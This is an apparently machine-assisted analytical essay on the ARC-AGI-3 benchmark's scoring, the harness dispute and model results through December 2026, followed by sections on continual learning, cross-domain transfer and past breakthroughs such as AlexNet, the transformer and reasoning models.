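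The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few moves the player needs compared with people. Exploring costs moves just as carrying out a plan does, so blind trial and error lowers the score. At launch the formula for one level was

level score = min(1, h/a)²

where h is the human number of actions and a is the AI's. If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. With 20 actions the AI scores 25%, and with 10 it scores 100%. In practice official tests stop a model once it has used five times the human number, so the 100-action attempt would end after 50 actions and earn nothing. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

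A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on how efficiently a model plays, not just on the share of games it can solve. A model that finished every level of every game, but always took twice as many actions as the human, would score 25%. One that took about 3.6 times as many would score under 8%. Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions makes inefficient play look very bad and can make an improvement in efficiency look like a leap.

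### Who sets the human standard

The Foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and gave them 90 minutes to play a series of games they had never seen. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game qualified for the test only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level.

At launch, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. On April 14, 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had distorted the old standard. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best player might have just guessed well.

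At the same time, ARC Prize raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level could make up for poor play on another. The accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%, but the revised formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. Either way, no game can contribute more than 100% to the total.

The switch from the second-best player to the median player matters more than the cap. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions and the median player in 14. An AI that took 14 would have scored 51% under the launch rules and would score 100% now. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but AI systems were finishing hardly any levels at the time. An easier standard raises a model's score much more once the model can finish nearly all the levels.

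In another respect, the standard is harder than it sounds, because the median covers only people who completed the level and leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In its figures for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts solved the whole game, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished one game, while all 10 who tried another finished it.

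Individual first-time players don't reliably score above 90%, although the blogger Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans do. Most of them leave a game unfinished, and a player who misses even the last level loses about a fifth of the marks or more. The participants may not have been trying their hardest, though. They had at most half an hour per game and earned only $5 extra for finishing one.

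### From under 1% to 100%

The leading models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3 for several months after its launch and then improved very quickly.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
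| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the analysis of 160 game runs that produced the figure for GPT-5.5; Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Sol reached 7.8% in July, which Alberto called scandalously bad because it was far below what people manage, and scandalously good because it was about 18 times its predecessor's score. He extended the line on the chart and guessed that models would master the test by the end of the year. Astra did so within about two months with one of the two harnesses.

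The Foundation published the December scores on December 4 as part of its annual results, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed account of how a model learned the games. With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize compares it only with median players, so it is unclear how it would have done by the launch standard. But a second-best player would have to use about half as many actions as the median player to match that average.

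Astra kept notes in a compact notation that it invented as it played. A single line might record the level, the lengths of several moving parts and the order in which to lengthen or shorten them. In effect, Astra wrote down a small model of the game and used it to plan. This is much closer to what a thoughtful human player does than to trying every key.

The Foundation had not expected this. When it published its data on human players in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It had also predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI in their use of actions, because even a system that could solve a game would need far more exploration. Brute-force systems still do. The winner of a preview contest in 2025, which used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen and explored as much as possible, scored 12.58%. But once the leading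 language models had learned how a game worked, they generally used about as many actions as a person. If so, most of the rise in scores came from models learning how more games worked, and squaring the ratio exaggerated the rise less than one might fear.

Astra is much less economical with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. The ratio falls to about ten if we count only the games people finished, using their 42% success rate on the public games and adding the $5 bonus.

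ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity a human brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that with the price of using Astra is lopsided, because Astra's price also covers chips, staff and profit. Still, a system that needs half the moves and ten times the money is more efficient than a person only when moves are the scarce resource. Thinking does not count as a move, and Astra can do a great deal of it between moves.

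### The dispute over harnesses

The table above suggests that the model contributed more to Astra's score than the harness, the software around it, despite Constantin's (2026) headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. If the harness alone were responsible, Sol should have done about as well with a similar one, but it reached only 38.3%. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, while changing the model from Sol to Astra raised the score by 55 points under the standard harness and by 62 with reasoning preserved. The comparison is rough because OpenAI itself ran the test in which Sol scored 38.3%, but Astra with the standard harness also beat Sol with the more helpful one.

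It is harder to decide which of Astra's two scores to believe. With the standard harness, a model can keep its visible notes between moves, but it loses its hidden reasoning after every action. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

The Foundation originally decided that its official scores would use only a bare, uniform interface, arguing that a future AGI should not need special help with each new kind of task. It had seen how much such help could raise scores. Researchers at Duke University built a harness to provide this help, designed with three of the public games in view. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0.0% on yet another. By July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed harnesses whose makers reported scores of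 99% to 100% on the public games, in one case for $400. In such cases, some of the intelligence belongs to the engineers. However, the Duke result also shows that a model with an official score near zero could already play some of these games well with suitable support.

OpenAI challenged the policy in July, when it published the 38.3% score for Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's sensible answer. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost. In September, ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of score.

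By Chollet's rule, the Provider Adapter mostly removes a handicap. It contains no hints about the games, and it lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as human players do. Erasing a person's train of thought after every move would make a poor test of how fast that person learns. The detailed results also support this view. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort. Without it, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and most runs cost at least about twice as much, presumably because the model had to keep working out things it had already understood. On games that it solved both ways, Astra was 3.66 times as fast with the adapter and used about half as much text.

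Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from keeping the game's history available. People also remember what has happened in a game, though less perfectly. ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad, whereas Astra could write notes under both harnesses. Testers also can't see exactly what a company's system does with the reasoning it stores.

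The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what to write down when it will otherwise forget everything, and because it tests all companies' models under the same conditions. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra in December suggests that deciding what to write down is partly a separate skill. But the score with reasoning preserved is better for comparing how much experience people and AI need to learn a new game.

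A third setup, PRO-LONG, lets the model write and run code, which clearly goes beyond the conditions for human players. In a game resembling a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

### Practice on similar games

A more serious doubt is that the models may have practised similar tasks before the test. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, and counting moves measures only the experience. A model trained on thousands of puzzle games starts with far more relevant knowledge than a person who hasn't prepared, and it may need few moves for that reason alone.

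Developers have been able to do this since the format became public. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was developed after that, and that Anthropic has not explained its large gain. Guanghan Ning found a much smaller improvement on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically tied with Fable 5, which it had easily beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

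That is evidence about Opus 5, and Astra may be different. Astra's score also came from private games, which the Foundation designed to have little in common with the public ones. A model can't memorise solutions to private games, but it could still become an expert in the genre. Scores on several independent collections of games, made by people who had never seen ARC-AGI-3, would show much more clearly whether Astra learns quickly in general or only in games like these.

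Entrants in the ARC Prize contest had to use systems that run offline, without access to the big companies' models. Yi-Chia Chen, working with an Austrian group called the Fields Model Initiative, solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. Chen finished 1.4 points behind, and a team from Nvidia was almost 12 points behind Chen, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

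Tufa Labs' score is higher than the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard harness, but the two systems played different sets of private games, and Tufa Labs built its system only for the contest. ARC Prize describes the version entered for a mid-year prize as a small open model that wrote and ran Python code to play the games. The result shows that a system no longer needs an enormous model to learn an unfamiliar game efficiently, at least after engineers have spent months preparing it for games of that kind. No entrant won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

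### What the games leave out

The rules of the games are fixed, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a player can learn what a key does from a single observation. A doctor who gives a patient a drug learns much less from one trial, because the patient might have recovered anyway. In the games, nobody lies to the player or changes the goal halfway through. Every level has a solution, and the game shows at once when the player has found it.

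That last feature makes the games verifiable tasks. In March the Foundation argued that reasoning models could automate any field in which the underlying model had enough knowledge and could get exact feedback on its answers. Success at the games is compatible with that view. Learning just as efficiently from late or ambiguous feedback would be more surprising, but ARC-AGI-3 cannot test whether a model can do this.

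The games also rely on familiar concepts, even though they come without instructions. Their designers built them from objects, shapes, simple physics and characters with goals, because people could not have solved them otherwise. A maze with patrolling guards, for example, combines familiar ideas in a new way. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence against one version of the claim that AI adapts poorly to concepts unrelated to its training, namely that language models cannot work out unfamiliar rules from a little experience. It provides less evidence about concepts that are themselves new, as the idea of a gene once was to biologists. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027 and to aim it at what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones.

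The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, and players did all their learning in one sitting. A new employee keeps learning for months and remembers most of it from day to day, whereas Astra's weights do not change as it plays through the levels.

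## Is adaptability the one missing capability?

Whether current AI systems lack adaptability depends on which ability one means. The word covers learning a task during a session, keeping what one has learned, carrying skill from one field to an unrelated one, and forming concepts that the training data did not contain. Current systems are good at some of these and bad at others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can work out an unfamiliar game in one sitting, but its weights do not change as a result.

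### Transfer from one field to another

Developers train reasoning models largely on verifiable tasks in mathematics and programming. If this training made a model better at everything, developers could improve its work in law or medicine without training it on either. Several groups have tested this on small open models by training them in one field and measuring the change in others.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right.

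| Test (score in %) | Before training | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by about 11 points and did no harm on the other tests. The model that copied solutions became almost as good at competition mathematics but got worse at everything else in the table. Copying also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics,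 the gains did not extend to other fields.

Researchers disagree about how much training a model on mathematics improves its other skills. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that it helped with puzzles but often made programming worse. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,000 problems from one of six fields at a time. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for mathematics. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared four fields and found that mathematics transferred best. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on games improved at algebra, although it remained poor at the games. These experiments used different models and tests, so they do not establish a general ranking of fields.

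The models also probably weren't transferring anything they had learned in training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. They then trained another copy of the original model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, using a second model to score the quality of its replies without seeing correct answers. That copy scored 82.3% on the programming test, and its mathematics score rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% of the copy trained on mathematics.

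If practice at chatting improves mathematics as much as practice at mathematics, the training probably drew out ability that the model already had from pretraining. Yin and colleagues suggest the improvement could also come from the scoring model, which may favour correct reasoning. But *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also supports the pretraining explanation. Practice in other fields made models much better at mathematics, programming and science, which pretraining covers heavily, but only slightly better at logic, simulation and tables. Drawing out existing ability can't help much in a field that pretraining barely covered, which is where adaptability matters most.

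Transfer to open-ended conversation was weaker. On a test that compares a model's replies with another model's, mathematics training raised the win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, while chat training raised it to 61.2%. The models that leading companies sell are far larger than any of these and may transfer skills better.

### Learning during a session

Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that a model can learn a new task without changing its weights. But the benchmark's games give exact feedback and have little to do with ordinary work. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical experiment, in which a model with 9 billion weights worked through 109 tasks in four settings: repairing a code library, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries.

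The model made several rounds of 16 attempts at each task, but only the first round, before it had any experience of that task, counted. So it could beat a copy with no memory only if it had learned something useful from earlier tasks in the same setting. Just putting records of earlier attempts in its context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%.

The replayed experience also led the model to look up less information about its surroundings. This saved time, but the model often skipped inspecting the current task or checking its own work. When the experimenters added reinforcement learning, which adjusted the weights after each round, the model went back to checking more often and its success rate rose to 51.6%. Context accounted for about 21 of the 23 percentage points gained.

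The design probably favoured context, because no setting had more than 44 tasks. A year of an employee's experience would be far harder to fit into a context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

### Why new learning overwrites the old

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on one task can make it worse at another. Suppose a tiny network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, it should output 2 when both inputs are 1, and it has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. In task B, it should output 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Since x₂ is 0, w₂ has no effect on the output, so training on task B changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The network now gets task B right, but on task A it outputs 4 instead of 2.

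The same network could have done both tasks. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, it would output 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Training on B alone never reaches those weights, because none of its examples penalises a mistake on A. The same thing happens on a much larger scale when a developer trains a language model only on new material, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), by the CLE Team, traces the discovery to experiments in 1989. In a modern example, Huan and colleagues trained a model to copy mathematics solutions, and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

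Mixing examples of task A into the training for task B would lead the tiny network to the right weights. Developers do this with language models too, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. This protects old knowledge but can make new tasks harder to learn. The tiny network, for example, can't learn task B unless w₁ changes.

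A more popular method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. A rank-32 adapter, the size Mirtaheri and colleagues used, would add 2 × 4,000 × 32 = 256,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. A developer can remove the adapter to get the original model back. *Teaching AI to learn*, on the news site Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

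Brains seem to avoid the problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. As a result, people usually forget gradually.

### Why notes are only a partial substitute

AI companies mostly avoid forgetting by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model more to read. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. A harness can also store notes between sessions and put the relevant ones back into the context, where the model can use them straight away.

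But the model has to process the notes again whenever it uses them, which takes computation, and old and new experience have to fit in the same limited space. The usual solution is to summarise the notes, but summaries leave out details. Patel (2025) found that Anthropic's coding agent often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He compares this to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt and the teacher then writes down what went wrong for the next student, so that nobody learns to play, however good the instructions become.

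Patel's saxophone example helps his argument because playing one is a physical skill that people can hardly put into words. Much office work is already text, and he concedes that summaries work better in software engineering. His point applies best to skills like an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy, which may take months to acquire and be almost as hard to write down.

Stored notes can also interfere with one another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule for repairing one type of programming error can end up in the instructions for another type, where it may not apply. Even when an agent retains old knowledge, it still has to work out when to use it.

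The CLE Team tested how well such systems build on experience at work. Its exam has 120 sequences of five assignments across 89 professional roles, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The agents kept their notes, but their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's coding harness, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback.

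These scores understate how often the agents pass the assignments they reach, because failing one assignment rules out all the later ones. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of passing every assignment it reaches. It will finish p⁵ of the sequences and pass (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)/5 of all assignments. If p is 75%, those figures are 24% and 46%, close to what Opus 5 achieved. Its totals therefore fit an agent that doesn't improve along the way, but they would also fit one that learns just enough to keep up with harder assignments. Telling whether an agent is learning would require comparing it with a copy whose notes had been erased.

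### Methods that change the weights

The idea of training a model while people use it dates back to at least 2010. The article *Dynamic evaluation* describes a method from that year in which a network predicted the next word, saw the right answer and immediately trained on it. The hard part is choosing which experiences should permanently change the model, then making thousands of such changes without damaging its other abilities.

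Google's Titans design, published in December 2024, adds to a larger model a small memory network that adjusts its own weights when it receives surprising input. The main model stays frozen. Google followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning, which was inspired by rhythms in the brain. Both attracted a lot of attention, but the publication Transformer describes them as possible precursors to continual learning, not solutions, and says that experiments in the field have been nowhere near the scale of a commercial product.

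Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, is designed to make weight changes almost instant. A second network reads a document and predicts the adapter that thousands of ordinary training steps would have produced. A commenter on Byrnes (2026), *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, saw it as evidence that language models were overcoming their disadvantage, but Byrnes did not count it as real continual learning. For him, that requires building wholly new ways of understanding on top of earlier ones, not just storing a document quickly.

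Direct comparisons do not yet show that changing the weights works better than adding to the context. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, adding to the context gave the largest gain of any single method. Combining it with reinforcement learning helped a little more, but another weight-changing method, in which the model learned from its own attempts with hindsight, had mixed effects. They also cite a study in which weight updates did better than context on an adversarial instruction-following task. The better method probably depends on the task and on how long the learning must last.

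Some researchers are much more confident. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His new company wants to build a trillion-weight system that learns continually and runs on 20 watts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But by October 2026, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) found that agents still could not reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

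### Concepts outside the training data

A system with perfect storage would still need to understand what it stored. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can use knowledge that is new to them. Its 1,899 expert-written tasks depend on accompanying texts, such as unfamiliar rule systems and procedures. Without the texts, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, so its training alone helped little. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods for helping models learn from the texts, and they worked little better than supplying the whole text.

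But a new rule system may consist entirely of familiar ideas. Byrnes proposes a harder experiment, which is to train a language model on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks into its context. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that went beyond the books. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to someone who understands matrices, and a model with fixed weights would have to work up from matrices to eigenvectors again for every word it produced. A student would also find the books baffling at first, but her brain would change as she studied. Byrnes said in March 2026 that nobody had done the experiment.

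His argument about imitation has the same basis. Suppose a language model learns to predict the moves of a game-playing program as the program improves over a million rounds of practice, and the developer then freezes the model's weights. To keep improving as the program would, the model would have to reproduce in its activations what the program did by repeatedly changing its weights. Byrnes thinks this is practically impossible for today's networks, so he concludes that a system can't learn how to keep learning just by imitating learners. He does not rule out adding continual learning to language models in some other way.

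Commenters objected that a model can write down its reasoning and read it back. A network with 100 layers can perform only about 100 steps in sequence before it produces a word, but writing 10,000 words allows about a million steps. The model could explain matrices to itself, then use that explanation to understand eigenvectors. Byrnes replied that the explanation would be another page of the textbook, which the model would have to understand from scratch each time. Astra's success with notes written in a notation it invented is some evidence against this. But ARC Prize designed the games around concepts that people already have, so the result doesn't settle what would happen with a truly new concept.

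Byrnes also said in March that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames in mathematics. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November is a good reason to re-examine that claim. The proof alone does not refute him, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it contains a new concept or a very long combination of old ones.

The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three kinds of estimate in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). If someone has measured the altitude along a straight road, interpolation estimates the altitude between two measurements, and extrapolation estimates it farther along the road. Hyperpolation estimates it in the fields on either side, which lie in a direction the data never covered. Ord connects AI's lack of fundamental creativity with a limited ability to hyperpolate.

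The distinction is clear for the road but much harder to apply to a language model. The model's training data varies in so many ways that it is difficult to show that a particular idea lies in a direction the data never covered. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be one way to find out, because the experimenter would choose what to leave out of the training data.

### Other accounts of what is missing

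Patel mostly blames AI's inability to keep learning. He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job was very useful, but replied that something else limits AI on most useful tasks. In 2025, AI agents could not match people given three hours for a programming task, and he thought this was usually because the agents were confused or worked badly. He also thought the gap in learning was a matter of degree, because AI systems learn less from each experience and are worse at judging their own work, and both abilities can improve gradually.

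In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named three gaps: continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. Continual learning is part of adaptability, but consistency is not. A model that solves a problem on Monday and fails the same problem on Tuesday has the necessary knowledge and skill but does not use them reliably.

Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly so that a program can reason with them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra built such models while it played. He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Later that month, Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported that, by Marcus's count, Astra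 met only one or two of his ten criteria for AGI.

Astra supports Marcus's view that symbolic models are useful, but not necessarily his doubts about language models. He acknowledges that little is known about how the system works. If OpenAI's engineers built in special symbolic machinery, Astra is a good example of what he has been recommending. If the model learned to write such notes through ordinary training, he was right that symbolic models were missing, but wrong that adding them would take special machinery.

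In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole field should make adaptability its goal. They say human intelligence is not really general, since even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is weak compared with a chess program. In their view, people are good at adapting to the range of tasks that mattered in human evolution. They therefore propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important, and judging those systems by how quickly they learn new tasks. To get there, they recommend learning from unlabelled data and building models of the world.

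This is a proposal about what to build and measure, so it provides little evidence that adaptability is what current systems lack. It also separates adaptability from generality. Several specialised systems that each learned quickly within one area could meet its goal, even if none matched an adult across the full range of mental tasks.

### Barriers that have already fallen

An earlier dispute gives some reason to doubt all these diagnoses. In 2022 Marcus argued that language models made absurd mistakes because they could not model the world. Scott Alexander replied in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* that later models had soon avoided most of the mistakes Marcus had listed earlier. He also put some of the same questions to a five-year-old, and suggested that human world models are messy patterns of thought that only approximate the ideal.

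Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the leading models that spring often correctly identified what an action did at one spot but misread the game as a whole. By September, Astra had largely stopped making this mistake, which had looked like a basic inability to model an unfamiliar world.

It is less clear that ordinary scaling removed these barriers. New methods, rather than larger models, solved the first ARC puzzles. OpenAI has not explained what made Astra so much better at the games. This history is a good reason not to call any gap permanent, but it leaves open whether closing one takes more computation or a new idea.

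Some gaps have lasted longer than others. GPT-5 made large gains over GPT-4 in other areas but was no better at long-term memory storage. We would expect this if more training improves what a model can do with fixed weights but doesn't allow those weights to change during use. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doesn't think this matters much. According to Transformer, he expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free", presumably because a good enough model could rely on the text it is given.

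### Testing the premise

Adaptability does not seem to be the only missing capability. If it were, a system that learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people should have few other weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra mastered those games when it could keep its reasoning, but it was still unreliable on questions about office documents. In October, OpenAI's research agents were failing more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

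A defender of the premise could say that the games test only learning within a session, and that some of an agent's failures at work may come from poor retention. Employees bring months of experience to a task, while an agent starts with only what someone has written down for it. This is plausible and would explain part of the difference between Astra's results on games and at work. But it changes the premise from a lack of adaptability in general to a lack of retention, and perhaps also of the ability to form new concepts. A method that supplied one of these two abilities would not necessarily supply the other.

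Poor retention also can't explain every failure. The people METR times on its tasks don't have months of experience with the project either, yet they complete tasks that AI agents fail. GPT-5 also often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed at it on another. A failure to learn is not the most natural explanation for this, because the model had the same information both times. Continual learning might still help, since people often become more reliable with practice.

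There is weak evidence that the different forms of adaptability are connected. Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the unfamiliar games under the standard conditions, and it also scored higher on the Continual Learning Exam, 47.7% to 33.2%. But two models are far too few to establish a pattern, and these two took the exam with different harnesses. Results for Astra on the exam, with and without its notes, would show much more clearly whether a model that learns a game quickly is also better at building on months of work.

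## Have single changes to deep learning caused sudden jumps before?

The argument's third premise is that one change to deep learning could supply whatever AI still lacks. Nobody can test that directly, but earlier changes offer some evidence. The cases people cite most are an image-recognition network from 2012, the transformer, reasoning models and, since September 2026, GPT-6 Astra. How well each one supports the premise depends on how much performance rose at once, what else had changed by then, and how long the wider effects took.

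### Image recognition in 2012

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had to decide which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's top five guesses. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, reached 15.3% with a network that became known as AlexNet. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%.

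At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, AlexNet's gain of 10.5 points equaled about 4.4 years of progress. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the year that had passed, which leaves a discontinuity of about 3.4 years. This estimate is rough because the earlier rate comes from a single year's change, but it is far below the ten years at which AI Impacts would call a discontinuity moderate.

No single idea explains the result. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, dated from the 1980s. The Toronto team built a large one out of units that trained faster than the usual kind. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. They trained it on two graphics cards made for computer games, with 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection that was only three years old. The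 winning entry also averaged the answers of several networks, and a single network had an error rate of about 18%. *AI Generations* (2025), a history of the field, argues that the event many people treat as the start of deep learning could not have happened without decades of earlier work on algorithms.

Google bought the team's company in 2013 and within months was using a similar network to search people's photos. Other researchers built deeper networks, and by 2015 the winning error rate in the contest was 3.6%. This follow-up work over three years reduced the error rate by slightly more than the original jump had.

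### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading language networks, including the LSTM, read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer processes many words at once and uses a mechanism called attention to determine how much each word's representation draws on the others. Researchers had been adding attention to older networks since 2014. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) showed that attention could work without the older networks, and the resulting design suited chips that do many calculations in parallel.

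The immediate gain was modest. The best model in "Attention Is All You Need" scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, about two points more than the best earlier system.

Much more had to change before ChatGPT was possible. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took roughly 14,000 times as much computation to train as the larger model in the 2017 paper. Developers also learned to train models on human demonstrations and ratings. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

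It is therefore hard to say when the jump happened. The transformer was introduced in 2017, but most of its effects came only after an enormous increase in computation. When ChatGPT was released in 2022, developers could already pay to use models closely related to the one behind it, so what was new was largely the free chat window.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It combined reinforcement learning, which was decades old, with having the model write out its steps, which researchers had known since 2022 to improve language models' answers. The combination raised the score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians from 12% for GPT-4o to 74% for the full version of o1. OpenAI reported that accuracy kept rising as it used more computation to train the model and to answer each question. Like the transformer, the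 new method was valuable largely because it gave developers a productive way to use more computation.

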